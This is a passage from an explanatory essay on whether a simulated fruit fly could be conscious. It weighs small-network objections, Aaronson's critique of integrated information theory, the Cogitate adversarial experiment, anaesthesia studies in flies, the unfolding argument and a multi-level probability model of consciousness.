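| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Empty |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Shadow |

The weak sugar at step 1 leaves no trace. The stronger sugar at step 2 crosses the threshold, and the workspace still holds it at step 3, after the stimulus has gone. At step 4 a moderate shadow can't enter because the workspace is occupied. A very strong shadow first clears the workspace and then enters it. So the program has specialised units, competition, a store that holds one item at a time, broadcast, and a small version of ignition. A programmer could write it in about a dozen lines.

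### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that for each leading model of consciousness, a very small network can have the features the model requires, though hardly anyone would call it conscious. If loops of activity are enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other are conscious. If consciousness only takes a competition whose winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs, seven neurons are enough. If it only takes a loop between perception and action, a thermostat is conscious.

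A row of ten billion neurons, each linked only to its neighbours, seems no likelier to be conscious than a row of three, so requiring larger networks wouldn't rule out implausible cases. Requiring attention doesn't help much either, because a small network can have attention if a second small group of cells sends it one extra input. Nor does requiring cognition, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2.

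Another reply is that the network must be complex. Before he developed integrated information theory, Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of complexity that is high for a cluster of neurons with weak links to the outside and many possible internal states. Herzog and colleagues meet this requirement with nine neurons in three groups of three. Each neuron's state is a string of bits, and the neurons in a group set each bit to the majority value. The first bit takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, so the whole string matches across the group in under 200 milliseconds, however long it is.

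Herzog and colleagues think that loops, attention and complexity are probably necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They propose the small networks as a benchmark that any theory should have to pass.

Doerig and colleagues add that higher-order theories face a dilemma. If a higher-order thought is a second stage of processing that represents the first, any program with such a stage is conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, the theory avoids that result but no longer gives us a way to tell which other systems have thoughts.

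They also describe a "large network argument", which is a problem for anyone who accepts that tiny networks are conscious. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and a theorist has to explain which of them has the experience we call ours. The immune system might also count as conscious, since it can be described as broadcasting signals from a central store.

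The same difficulty affects the fly model of Shiu and colleagues. Sugar and bitter taste compete in its feeding circuit, but this competition didn't look like a workspace because the result stays within the feeding system. But the whole six-unit program is barely larger than a feeding circuit. If the program counts as having a workspace, perhaps the circuit does too, whatever the rest of the brain does. Integrated information theory has an exclusion rule that determines which of several overlapping systems is conscious. Albantakis, who works on that theory, points out that workspace theory has no such rule.

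### Ordinary software

Shiller makes a similar argument about commercial software in *Google could build a conscious AI in three months*. The title is deliberately bold, and he doubts both it and his added claim that Microsoft could have done the same in 1990. But he thinks a small team could quickly write a program that would count as conscious under a straightforward application of existing theories. To meet workspace theory's conditions, the program would need modules for things like memory, perception, movement and introspection, and a shared store that they could all write to and read from.

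The modules could work very badly. Shiller compares them to a clumsy robot's legs, which are still legs even if the robot falls over whenever it walks. Intelligence and flexibility may go with consciousness in animals because evolution produced them together, but engineers can build one without the other. So a program could meet the conditions for a workspace without behaving like any animal, and a virtual fly that walks well might not meet them.

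Shiller expects most theorists to deny that such a program is conscious, partly because they don't want their field to look eccentric. But he also thinks their theories have a gap, because theorists designed them mainly to distinguish conscious from unconscious states of human brains, not humans from crude imitations of human architecture. He concludes that the program would be difficult to rule out, because people who wanted to do so could not yet say what it lacked.

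In the discussion below the essay, a reader estimates that fewer than 1,000 neurons, and very probably 100 or fewer, could meet several theories at once on a minimal interpretation. For example, one neuron could represent an internal state and another could represent the first. Shiller answers that this requires an extremely simplistic theory of representation. Representation in a fuller sense is a good candidate for what the tiny programs lack. In the six-unit program, the number called "sugar" could stand for warmth or light without any change inside the program. A fly's representation of sugar is connected to hunger, digestion, memory and other tastes, and those connections might make it a representation of sugar in particular. If so, a simulated fly needs enough of them as well as a workspace. The model of Shiu and colleagues lacks some of them, because it has no hunger and can't learn.

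### Aaronson's conscious grid

Integrated information theory has a similar problem, though it involves physical circuits rather than programs. Its proponents accept that a pair of interacting units has a tiny amount of consciousness. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson says he could accept that too, but he objects that the theory implies some systems that do almost nothing are far more conscious than people.

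His example is a system that stores a list of n numbers. At each step it treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points, keeping only the remainders after division by a prime number p. Suppose n is 2, p is 7 and the list is (3, 2), which stands for 3 + 2x. At x = 1 the value is 5, and at x = 2 it is 7, which leaves a remainder of 0, so the new list is (5, 0). Changing either old number would have changed both new ones.

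The same holds for longer lists. However we divide the system in two, each part affects the other as much as it possibly could, and Φ, which depends on the division that does the least damage, is therefore very high. Aaronson uses an older formula for Φ, which gives no definite answer for this system. To get one, he calculates only half of the values and uses each one twice. The result is

Φ = (n / 2) × log₂ p

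which is half of all the information the system can hold. With n at about 10¹⁴, Φ would be higher than any plausible estimate for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, a calculation that DVD players use to correct errors.

A real machine would need wires and gates to do this, and each gate would connect to only a few others, which might lower Φ. Aaronson replies that sparse networks can also be highly integrated. In an expander graph, each unit has few links, but dividing the network into two large parts always cuts many links.

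In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, replying that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it was large enough. Aaronson notes that the grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows, so splitting it in half means cutting about 1,000 links. If the same gates formed a single line, cutting one link would split it, and Φ would stay tiny.

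Tononi argues that a theory of consciousness should be judged by evidence, not common sense, which once held that the Sun went round the Earth. He cites as evidence that people remain conscious without a cerebellum, whose wiring seems badly suited to integration. He also asks Aaronson to look at a blank wall. Even that experience contains many places, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Tononi thinks the experience requires something physical with a matching structure of causes and effects, and that a grid has one. His colleagues later developed this idea into a detailed account of why space feels extended, which Albantakis counts among the theory's achievements.

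Aaronson answers that a rope also has a structure we can see, with points to the left and right of one another, but the theory denies consciousness to a line of gates. His better argument is that we judge a theory of consciousness by clear cases, such as that people are conscious and toasters aren't, just as we would throw away a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. Tononi also relies on such a case when he assumes that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own. If he can count that as an uncontroversial fact in favour of his theory, it is hard to see why the unconsciousness of a grid can't count against it.

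Aaronson's objection does less to undermine the theory's conclusion about simulated flies. He argues that a high Φ isn't sufficient for consciousness, but he allows that it might be one necessary condition among several. Someone could agree with him about the grid and still deny that a fly simulated on an ordinary computer is conscious, on the grounds that the computer's Φ is too low. But she would lose a reason to think that a chip wired like a fly's brain would be conscious.

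### The specificity problem

The tiny programs are an extreme case of what Henry Shevlin calls the specificity problem (*Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, 2021). Researchers develop their theories by studying people, and no animal or machine has exactly the human architecture. To apply a theory to a fly, we need to know which human features the fly has to share, and most theories don't specify them. In global workspace theory, for example, it is unclear how simple the sharing of information can be, or whether a workspace must serve particular human abilities, such as planning, self-awareness or memory for past events (SelfAwarePatterns, *The specificity problem*, 2022).

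The choice of features decides whether the fly qualifies:

| What a conscious system must have | Six-unit program | Living fly, and a faithful copy of it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for a small store, and broadcast | Yes | Possibly |
| The above, and some monitoring of its own states | Yes, with a seventh unit | Possibly, though the evidence comes mostly from bees |
| The above, and general reasoning | No | Doubtful |
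| The above, and lasting memories of its own past | No | Doubtful |
| The above, and a human-like cortex | No | No |

A seventh unit could provide crude self-monitoring by switching on when the taste and vision units differ by more than 1.5, indicating that the program's own competition had a clear winner. The program could be set to feed only when both this unit and A were on. In the earlier table, it would feed at step 3, when nothing competes with the sugar, but not at step 4, when the shadow does.

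The theory's own supporters face the specificity problem when they apply it to machines. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on a finding by the AI company Anthropic that one of its language models has a small set of internal representations that it can report and use flexibly in reasoning. They say that to be conscious, a machine needs a workspace that gives it global availability of information and self-monitoring. In their view, being conscious of something is having it in the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They think it largely doesn't matter whether the workspace has its own dedicated cells, as they think it does in the brain.

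But Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between the model and a person as reasons for caution. The model has no body, no enduring memory of episodes, hardly any self-sustaining activity and a different sense of self. If the two properties are enough for consciousness, it isn't clear why a missing body should matter. A fly has a body and self-sustaining activity, but it is much less certain whether it has memories of episodes or a sense of self. Dehaene and Naccache don't say which of these differences would rule a system out.

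Further research on people may not solve the problem. Birch argues that, on one common form of materialism, the word "consciousness" may not pick out a single property. Several properties may always occur together in fully conscious people but separately in other animals, in which case no experiment on people could show which of them the word refers to. Human-like broadcast and simpler broadcast could be two such properties. A fly might have only one of them, and there would then be no further fact about whether it was conscious.

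### More conditions, or more units

Theorists can add conditions taken from human psychology to exclude the tiny programs. Michel and Lau defend Lau's reality monitoring theory this way in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, stressing that the monitor must send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They also doubt that small networks can have the concepts that Rosenthal's theory requires.

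This rules out the simulated forager with a reality monitor, which had nothing resembling general reasoning. It also weakens the case for the fly. A bee that learns a new rule and applies it to different displays may have a modest form of general reasoning, but this is harder to argue for a fly. Michel and Lau accept that an artificial system could be conscious in principle, but suspect that one able to do all this in real time might have to be so much like a brain that it was essentially biological.

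As long as nobody knows which conditions are right, copying an animal has an advantage over writing a program to fit a theory. A faithful simulation of a fly's brain has all of the fly's functional organisation, including any parts that theorists have missed. If flies are conscious because of their functional organisation, the simulation is a safer candidate for consciousness than a small program that has only the parts in a published definition.

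Requiring a minimum size seems less promising. Doerig and colleagues point out that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron. Albantakis adds that a threshold of size or complexity is unscientific if its only purpose is to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion, and that any complete theory will imply that there is a simplest possible conscious system. The variety of things a system can represent might still affect how much it experiences. A workspace that can only hold "sugar" or "shadow" has very little to be conscious of, but that doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

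### Sea slugs, electrons and the limits of a concept

A more modest response is to limit the theories to people. Albantakis, following Birch, describes a cautious interpretation on which workspace theorists claim only that global broadcast is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans. The six-unit program is then not a counterexample, but the theory also has no implications for flies or simulated flies. The opposite response is to accept that the program is conscious to a very small degree.

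Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* records a disagreement about how far the concept of consciousness extends beyond clear human cases. Tomasik, of the Foundational Research Institute, and Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, both thought that consciousness is physical and functional, that it varies along many dimensions, and that no sharp line separates conscious from unconscious systems. But Muehlhauser thought a system must have certain features, interacting in the right way, to be conscious at all, while Tomasik thought everything fits the concept to some degree. For example, a person might fit it 99% and an electron about 0.01%.

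Muehlhauser objected that we don't use other concepts like this. Someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs, even though sea slugs are only a finite distance from such buildings in some space of concepts. Similarly, an electron isn't furniture to even a tiny degree, because although the concept of furniture has fuzzy edges, electrons are far outside them.

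Tomasik replied that even a very poor fit to a concept can matter when the number of things is enormous. Someone who wanted as many tables as possible, and had to choose between one table and a vast number of electrons, would need to decide whether an electron counted as even slightly a table. The same question arises for small programs, since a computer can run many copies of them. If a six-unit program fitted the concept of consciousness as poorly as an electron fits the concept of a table in his illustration, 10,000 copies would together count about as much as one person.

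Tomasik suggested comparing such systems by rough measures such as program size, the number of neurons, or the square root of that number. The fly model has 127,400 neurons, and the cortex and cerebellum of a human brain have about 85 billion between them, so the fly scores about one 670,000th of a person by neuron count and about one 800th by square root. Muehlhauser didn't think counting could replace understanding what the parts do. He would not care about a giant look-up table that imitated a person's behaviour, even if it used more computation than a brain, and he said he would need to understand insect brains better before deciding about insects.

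Muehlhauser could learn more from experiments about what a fly's brain does, but they might not end his disagreement with Tomasik, which is partly about how to use the word "conscious" and what to care about. If the six-unit program doesn't count as conscious, as Muehlhauser would presumably say, then 10,000 copies of it contain no consciousness either.

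## What experiments can and cannot decide

Whether a simulated fly could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Experiments that test theories against each other have produced results that challenge the two best-known neuroscientific theories. But every subject has had a living brain, which a simulated fly lacks, so these experiments have not tested whether consciousness requires one.

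### The Cogitate experiment

In 2018, Lucia Melloni and other researchers began planning an "adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of two rival theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory (IIT), would design a test together with neutral colleagues (The New York Times, 2025). The group became the Cogitate Consortium. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The supporters agreed in advance which findings would count against their theories, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

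The study had 256 participants. The team scanned 120 with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. All of them watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown clearly for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for two target pictures. In some blocks the targets were a face and an object, so letters didn't matter to the task, and in others it was the reverse. The researchers could therefore measure the brain's response to a picture that people saw clearly but had no reason to report.

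| | Workspace theory predicted | IIT predicted | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what someone sees | Prefrontal cortex, among other areas | Mainly the back of the cortex, with nothing added by prefrontal cortex | Category in both places, orientation reliably only at the back |
| Activity while a picture stays in view | Brief ignition when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity that lasts as long as the picture | No prefrontal ignition at the end, and lasting activity at a few sites at the back |
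| Synchrony between areas | Brief, between category areas and prefrontal cortex | Lasting, between category areas and early visual cortex | Neither, on the agreed measure |

Workspace theory did worst at predicting what happens when the picture disappears. It predicted that prefrontal areas would respond once when the picture appeared and again when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method can detect it. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode that responded both times, but its responses came earlier than the theory allows.

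Prefrontal activity also carried less information about what participants saw than the theory suggests. Using recordings from the implanted electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time from prefrontal activity, and over 95% of the time from activity at the back of the brain. It could not tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was turned, although participants could see this clearly. If people are conscious only of what is in the workspace, and the workspace is prefrontal, then prefrontal activity should have contained the direction of the face.

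IIT narrowly passed the agreed test on duration. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture lasted, and of the 53 that responded selectively to faces, only eight did. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on screen longer. IIT failed most directly on synchronisation, because early visual areas and category areas stayed synchronised for less than 0.75 seconds, and at lower frequencies than the theory's supporters had predicted.

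Tononi's group replied that the results support their main claim, that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They blamed the missing synchrony partly on having only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex, and suggested that they may have predicted the wrong frequencies. The complaint about electrodes is fair, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that the shortage may matter. Changing the predicted frequencies after seeing the results is less convincing, unless a new experiment confirms the revised prediction.

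Supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data, and Dehaene still presented ignition as a key prediction in his Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026). A supporter could say that participants had no reason to care when a picture vanished, so its disappearance may never have entered the workspace. But the screen going blank changes what people see, and Ferrante and colleagues think the change should have registered in the workspace somehow.

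These experiments don't test the parts of the theories that matter most for a simulated fly. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the general claims of both theories are hard to test directly, so they tested where and when each theory predicts consciousness will appear in a human brain. Tononi could revise his view of which cortical areas form the complex and still hold that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness. Dehaene could move the workspace out of prefrontal cortex, which would help the case for consciousness in insects, since they have no prefrontal cortex.

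The results also bear on theories the consortium didn't set out to test. Some higher-order theories place the contents of visual experience in prefrontal cortex, as workspace theory does. Recurrent processing theory, on which loops of activity in sensory areas are enough for consciousness, emphasizes the back of the brain, as IIT does. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that a test like this counts against a type of prediction, so it can weaken several theories without showing which is right.

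More tests are coming. Cogitate's press release on the German science news service idw mentions a second large experiment on the same two theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare the theories in monkeys and mice. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (2025) describes another collaboration, which compares IIT with predictive processing. These experiments may narrow the choice between theories of living brains and so indirectly shift opinion about simulations.

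### Flies awake and under anaesthetic

Insects have no prefrontal cortex, but researchers can estimate integrated information in any brain they can record from. In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal* (2021), Leung, Cohen and colleagues did this in 13 fruit flies. They inserted a thin probe with 16 electrodes through each fly's eye, so that it reached from the edge of the brain to the centre. They analysed 18 seconds of activity while the fly was awake and 18 seconds while it was anaesthetised with isoflurane. The flies moved their legs and abdomens in response to puffs of air when awake but not when anaesthetised.

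Leung and colleagues subtracted the signals of neighbouring electrodes to get 15 channels, and counted a channel as "on" when its voltage was above its median and "off" otherwise. For each combined state of the channels, they worked out from the recordings how likely each channel was to be on 4 milliseconds later. This gave them the kind of transition table that IIT needs. Larger tables quickly become impossible to analyse, so the team took four channels at a time, which gives 16 states, and covered all 1,365 possible sets. For each set, they calculated Φ with an earlier version of the theory's formulas, along with 15 smaller values, one for each group of channels within the set. They called these 15 values the integrated information structure.

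Φ fell under the anaesthetic in 12 of the 13 flies. The smaller values fell too, for groups of every size and throughout the brain. Within a single fly, the 15 values together distinguished waking from anaesthesia better than Φ did. When the team trained the classifier on some flies and tested it on another, the 15 values and Φ did about equally well.

Two results were unexpected. Φ was slightly higher towards the edge of the brain, where many researchers think signals run mostly one way, from the eyes inwards. A strictly one-way network has no Φ, so this is evidence of feedback there. The values for single channels fell the most, although anaesthetics are known for disrupting communication over long distances. Leung and colleagues suggest that single-channel values may partly reflect how strongly a channel's activity depends on its own past.

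The fall in Φ fits IIT, but it is weak evidence for the theory. We don't know that flies are conscious, so we don't know that these flies lost consciousness, only that they stopped responding. Each fly was also awake first and then anaesthetised, so the passage of time may have contributed to the fall. Leung and colleagues say that their results can neither confirm nor refute the theory.

The estimate is also a much more limited measure than the Φ that IIT defines. Calculating true Φ would require describing the whole brain at the right grain and searching for the complex. The four channels each picked up electrical activity from many cells, and together they are a tiny sample of a brain with more than 100,000 neurons. The threshold between "on" and "off" was chosen for convenience and doesn't reflect a property of the fly.

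The largest gap is between watching a system and intervening in it. Leung and colleagues illustrate it with two flies that receive the same stimulation. Suppose the flies sit in separate boxes and watch the same lamp. The lamp is on half the time and has a 90% chance of staying in its current state from one step to the next. If one channel in each fly follows the lamp, then whenever the first fly's channel is on, the second fly's has a 90% chance of being on a step later. From the recordings, one fly would appear to affect the other. But if an experimenter forced the first fly's channel on at random moments, the second fly's channel would still be on only half the time.

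Suppose a programmer built a fly model accurate enough to reproduce these voltages, then estimated Φ from the simulated voltages in the same way. The estimate would be as high as the living fly's, and it would fall when the programmer simulated the anaesthetic, because it measures a pattern in the voltages that a fly and its simulation can share. Yet according to IIT, the computer running the model would have almost no consciousness throughout, because true Φ depends on the computer's own circuits.

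### Organisation and material

Experiments on anaesthesia in other species have given similar results. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* reports that a related measure, calculated between pairs of brain regions, fell under anaesthesia in people, macaques, marmosets and mice. The only exception was one combination of drugs in mice. However many species researchers add, each comparison is between one state of a living brain and another:

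| | Normal organisation | Disrupted organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Awake person, mouse or fly | The same animal under anaesthetic |
| Computer | Faithful simulation | Simulation with simulated anaesthetic |

The experiments fill in only the top row. An anaesthetic also changes many things in a living brain at once. It can stop information from spreading, weaken feedback and disturb the large-scale rhythms that go with attention in flies. Dehaene, Tononi and Godfrey-Smith can each point to the change that matters in their own theory.

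Suppose two people agree that consciousness requires a certain organisation and disagree only about whether it also requires living cells. Experiments on living brains cannot help settle this disagreement, because the cells are alive in every experiment, so each result is equally likely on both views.

To separate the effects of organisation and material on consciousness, we would need a case with the same organisation in a different material. A faithful simulation might be one, and researchers could run it and observe its behaviour. But the simulated fly would lift its proboscis for sugar whether or not it tasted anything, because the programmer had copied the circuit that makes a real fly do so. To fill in the bottom row, we would need a sign of experience that a correct model would not produce automatically.

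### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed a related problem into an argument against IIT in 2019. The unfolding argument relies on unfolded networks like the one in Kanai and Ma's example, and runs as follows:

1. Scientists find out what someone is conscious of from what she says or does.
2. For any network with loops, an engineer could in principle build a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
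3. The two networks say and do the same things, so no experiment that relies on reports or behaviour can tell which of them is conscious.
4. Recordings of their internal activity would reveal the loops, but to treat loops as a sign of consciousness is to assume the theory under test.
5. IIT implies that the network with loops can be conscious and that the network without loops is not.
6. So either IIT is wrong about this, or no experiment can show that it is right.

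In Kanai and Ma's original two-bit machine, with the input held fixed, each bit determines the other's next state. The method that gave A and B a φₛ of 0.49 ibits gives this pair 1 ibit, while the unfolded version has a φₛ of zero. Unfolding a brain would take far more units. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has 127,400 neurons, and unfolding it would require one copy of them for every 1.8 milliseconds, the time a spike takes to arrive, or about 71 million neurons for one second of the fly's life. But the argument only requires that such a network could exist.

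Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who also worked on the fly study, replied with colleagues that the argument is too narrow because it counts only inputs and outputs as evidence. Researchers learn about consciousness by relating reports to what happens inside the brain. For example, they can disrupt feedback to someone's visual cortex and ask whether she still sees the picture. But this works because disrupting the feedback can change what she says. The unfolded network behaves exactly like the original, so there is no difference in reports to relate to the differences inside the networks.

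In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi accept, citing a 1965 theorem, that a system can generally perform any computation without feedback. They conclude that behaviour is the wrong test for consciousness. Engineers can program a camera to find a dot on a screen, but a person who finds it also has the experience of extended space that Tononi described to Aaronson. They argue that if a system's causal structure accounts for every such feature of an experience, we should infer that the system has the experience.

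If IIT could explain features of how people experience space, it would have support that doesn't depend on comparing a network with its unfolded copy. Scientists often accept what a successful theory implies about things they can't observe. But a rival theory might explain the same features by the way a brain organises information about space, which a program could copy. IIT would have to explain human experience better than that rival before anyone could rely on what it implies about computers, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

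Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects nearly every theory. In their general description, an experiment produces a set of data, o. The experimenter uses the theory to predict an experience, pred(o), from some of the data, usually about the brain, and infers an experience, inf(o), from other data, usually reports. The theory fails if the two don't match.

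In the experiment in which people saw or missed a masked digit, a participant who says she saw the digit also shows the late surge of brain activity that workspace theory associates with seeing. If a machine gave the same answers for the same inputs but worked quite differently inside, without the surge, experimenters would still infer from its answers that it saw the digit, but the theory would predict that it did not. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that such a machine would falsify the theory, and that a similar substitute exists for any theory that makes its predictions from internal data.

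A theorist could avoid this by tying the prediction strictly to the report. A behaviourist does this by saying that being conscious of a digit just is being disposed to report it. The prediction and the report could then never conflict, so no experiment could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think Baars's version of workspace theory arguably belongs in this group, since information in the workspace is by definition available for report.

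They also give a reason not to dismiss a theory just because its implications are strange. By their standard, Aaronson's grid does not refute IIT, because we have no separate evidence about whether the grid is conscious. For the same reason, the claim that a perfect simulation of a conscious fly would feel nothing does not refute IIT.

Their conclusion that nearly every current theory is already false depends on trusting the substitute's reports as we trust a person's. We have reason to trust people, because each of us knows that our own reports usually go with experiences, and other people have brains like ours. A huge table of prepared answers could also print "I saw the digit", but hardly anyone would believe it. If we don't trust the substitute's reports, they neither falsify nor support the theory.

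The replies show that experiments can still refute theories of the human brain, as the failed predictions in the Cogitate study illustrate, and that the unfolding argument doesn't make IIT unscientific. But they don't provide a way to check what a theory implies about a system that behaves like a conscious animal and works differently inside, such as a simulated fly on a conventional computer. This is as much a problem for someone who thinks the simulation is conscious as for someone who denies it.

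### From people to simulated flies in steps

Tim Bayne and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers could extend tests of consciousness gradually, starting with healthy adults, whose reports can show whether a test works. Researchers would then test people who are somewhat different, such as patients with brain injuries who can't speak, and later infants and other animals. At each stage, they would trust a test more if it agreed with tests that relied on different assumptions, and revise it if it didn't. This approach doesn't require a finished theory at the start, and it might well tell us something about living flies.

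Extending these experiments to flies would require tests that don't depend on a cortex. That rules out the late brain waves in the digit experiment and Cogitate's prefrontal measures. Leung and colleagues' estimate and the beta rhythms that lock on to attended objects are better candidates, but researchers would first have to show that similar measures in people match what they report experiencing. The planned experiments on monkeys and mice could provide some of the intermediate evidence between people and flies.

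Comparing mammals with insects would also vary the material a little. Glutamate is the main transmitter that excites neurons in a mouse's brain, but in a fly's central brain it mostly inhibits them. If the same signs of consciousness went with the same kind of organisation in both animals, it would be hard to argue that a particular transmitter is essential. But both animals have cells that maintain themselves and membranes that carry electrical rhythms, so this result would not count against Seth's or Godfrey-Smith's proposals.

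The step from a living fly to a simulated one is much larger. People with artificial parts in their brains might provide a useful intermediate case, since they can tell us what they experience. If a surgeon replaced a small piece of a patient's visual cortex with a chip, and part of her view went missing, the chip must have failed to do something the neurons did. If she noticed no difference, that would encourage defenders of Chalmers's argument, but Block would repeat his objection that unchanged reports don't show that experience is unchanged.

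Even if researchers had a test that worked in people, mice and flies, they would have to decide where to measure a simulated fly. If they applied the test to the simulated voltages, a faithful model would pass for the same reason that it would match Leung and colleagues' estimate. If they applied it to the processor's circuits, the simulation would probably fail, whatever the program was doing. Choosing the voltages assumes that consciousness depends on the program's organisation rather than on the hardware, and choosing the circuits assumes the reverse.

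## How the verdict changes with the weight given to each theory

Until experiments settle which theory of consciousness is true, we can assign a probability to each theory, work out what each one implies, and see how much the verdict depends on those probabilities. The table shows what the four families of theory imply for a fly simulated on an ordinary computer.

| Model detail | Global workspace | Higher-order | Integrated information | Biological |
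|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | No, unless the controller happens to contain a workspace | No, unless the controller happens to represent its own states | Almost none | No |
| Cognitive architecture | Yes, if the program has a workspace | Yes, if the program represents its own states in the right way | Almost none | No |
| Point neurons | Yes, if flies have a workspace and the model keeps it | Yes, if flies have higher-order representations and the model keeps them | Almost none | No |
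| Full biophysics and neuromodulators | As for point neurons, with less risk of losing the workspace | As for point neurons, with less risk of losing the representations | Almost none | No |
| Molecules and metabolism | The same, with less risk again | The same, with less risk again | Almost none | No, except perhaps on the modest version of Seth's view |
| Does the hardware matter? | No, if the program really runs | No, if the program really runs | Yes, and a physical circuit for each neuron might be enough | Yes, and it would need membrane-like parts (Godfrey-Smith) or life (Seth) |

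Adding detail to the model rarely changes an answer. Molecular detail matters in its own right only on the modest version of Seth's view, under which simulating the right kind of bodily regulation might be enough. Theorists within the same family of theories also disagree. On the strictest reading of the neuronal workspace theory, which requires a primate cortex, every answer in the first column would be "no" for a fly.

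### Five levels and one total

In September 2026 Chandaria and colleagues published a way to turn such a table into a single probability. Their method describes a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computation, how its physical parts constrain one another, how it keeps itself alive, and how it interacts with its surroundings. Levels 3 to 5 concern the physical system itself, whereas the five steps of model detail concern how much of an animal a program represents, so adding molecules to a fly model on a laptop makes no difference at those levels.

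Workspace and higher-order theories belong at level 2, integrated information theory at level 3 and Seth's view at level 4. Chandaria and colleagues treat Godfrey-Smith's rhythms as a restriction on level 3, rather than as a separate level. The restriction concerns which physical mechanism has to do the integrating. Under such a restriction, the calculation counts an indicator only if the required mechanism produces it.

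An indicator is a feature, such as recurrent processing or the regulation of body chemistry, that makes it more likely that a system has the organisation a level's theories look for. The model has 37 of them. The total is

P(C|E) = Σ P(L* = i) × P(C_i|E)

Here C means that the system is conscious, E is the evidence from the indicators, and L* is the critical level. C_i means that the system has the organisation that is sufficient according to theories at level i. The first factor is a belief about consciousness in general and the second is a belief about one system, so two people who agree on every fact about a fly can still reach different totals if they disagree about the first factor.

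In the strict version of the model the levels are nested, meaning that any system with the sufficient organisation at one level also has it at every coarser level. Chandaria and colleagues prove that two people who share all their evidence and disagree only about the critical level must then differ in a fixed direction. Whoever places the critical level at the coarser description must be at least as confident that the system is conscious. Consider levels 3 and 4. In every possible case where the system has the level 4 organisation, it has the level 3 organisation too, and there may be other cases where it has only the level 3 organisation. The probability for level 3 is therefore the probability for level 4 plus an amount that can't be negative:

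P(C₃|E) = P(C₄|E) + P(C₃|not C₄, E) × P(not C₄|E)

If the probability that the level 4 organisation is present is 0.3, and there is a 50% chance that the level 3 organisation is present when level 4 is missing, the probability for level 3 is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The same calculation applies between each level and the next, so a behaviourist must be at least as confident as a workspace theorist, who must be at least as confident as an integrated information theorist, and so on down to level 5.

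Nesting is an assumption, though. What every molecule in a fly does determines the fly's behaviour, but a system can satisfy a theory at a fine level without satisfying the theories at coarser ones. A patient with complete locked-in syndrome is awake and thinking but can't move even her eyes, so she has the computation without the behaviour. A simple organism might regulate its body well and have no workspace. Living flies may be like this, in which case biological theorists will be more confident than workspace theorists that flies are conscious. The predicted order is more plausible for a simulated fly on an ordinary computer, because a program can copy the fly's computation while the machine lacks the fly's causal structure and metabolism.

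Chandaria and colleagues therefore prefer a looser version. If a system has the organisation at one level, it has an 80% chance of having it at the next coarser level, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. The effect weakens with each further level. If we know only that a system has the level 4 organisation, the probability is 80% for level 3, 68% for level 2 and 61% for level 1. If we know only that it lacks the level 4 organisation, the figures are 20%, 32% and 39%.

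In one example, Chandaria and colleagues assess a living fly using indicator values they invented. The fly has all six indicators for keeping itself alive and nearly all of those for dealing with its surroundings, but only about half of those at the other three levels. With equal weight on the five levels, the total is 0.913. It falls to 0.841 with 40% of the weight on each of levels 1 and 2, and rises to 0.976 with 40% on each of levels 4 and 5. These totals imply an average probability of about 0.8 for levels 1 and 2, although the fly has only half of the indicators there. Part of the reason is that strong evidence from the living body passes up through the 80% links, so the high total depends on that 80% figure, which they also chose for illustration.

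Chandaria and colleagues didn't assess a simulated fly, which would have evidence at levels 1 and 2 and almost none below. The nearest published case is a generous reading of the evidence about today's language models, which gives a total of 0.397 with equal weights, 0.793 with most of the weight on levels 1 and 2, and 0.099 with most of it on levels 4 and 5. The 20% figure also fits simulations badly. It is meant to be how often a system has the coarser organisation without the finer one, and programmers write brain simulations to have the computation without the body. They warn more generally that figures suited to people may not apply to very different systems.

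### An invented example with four theories

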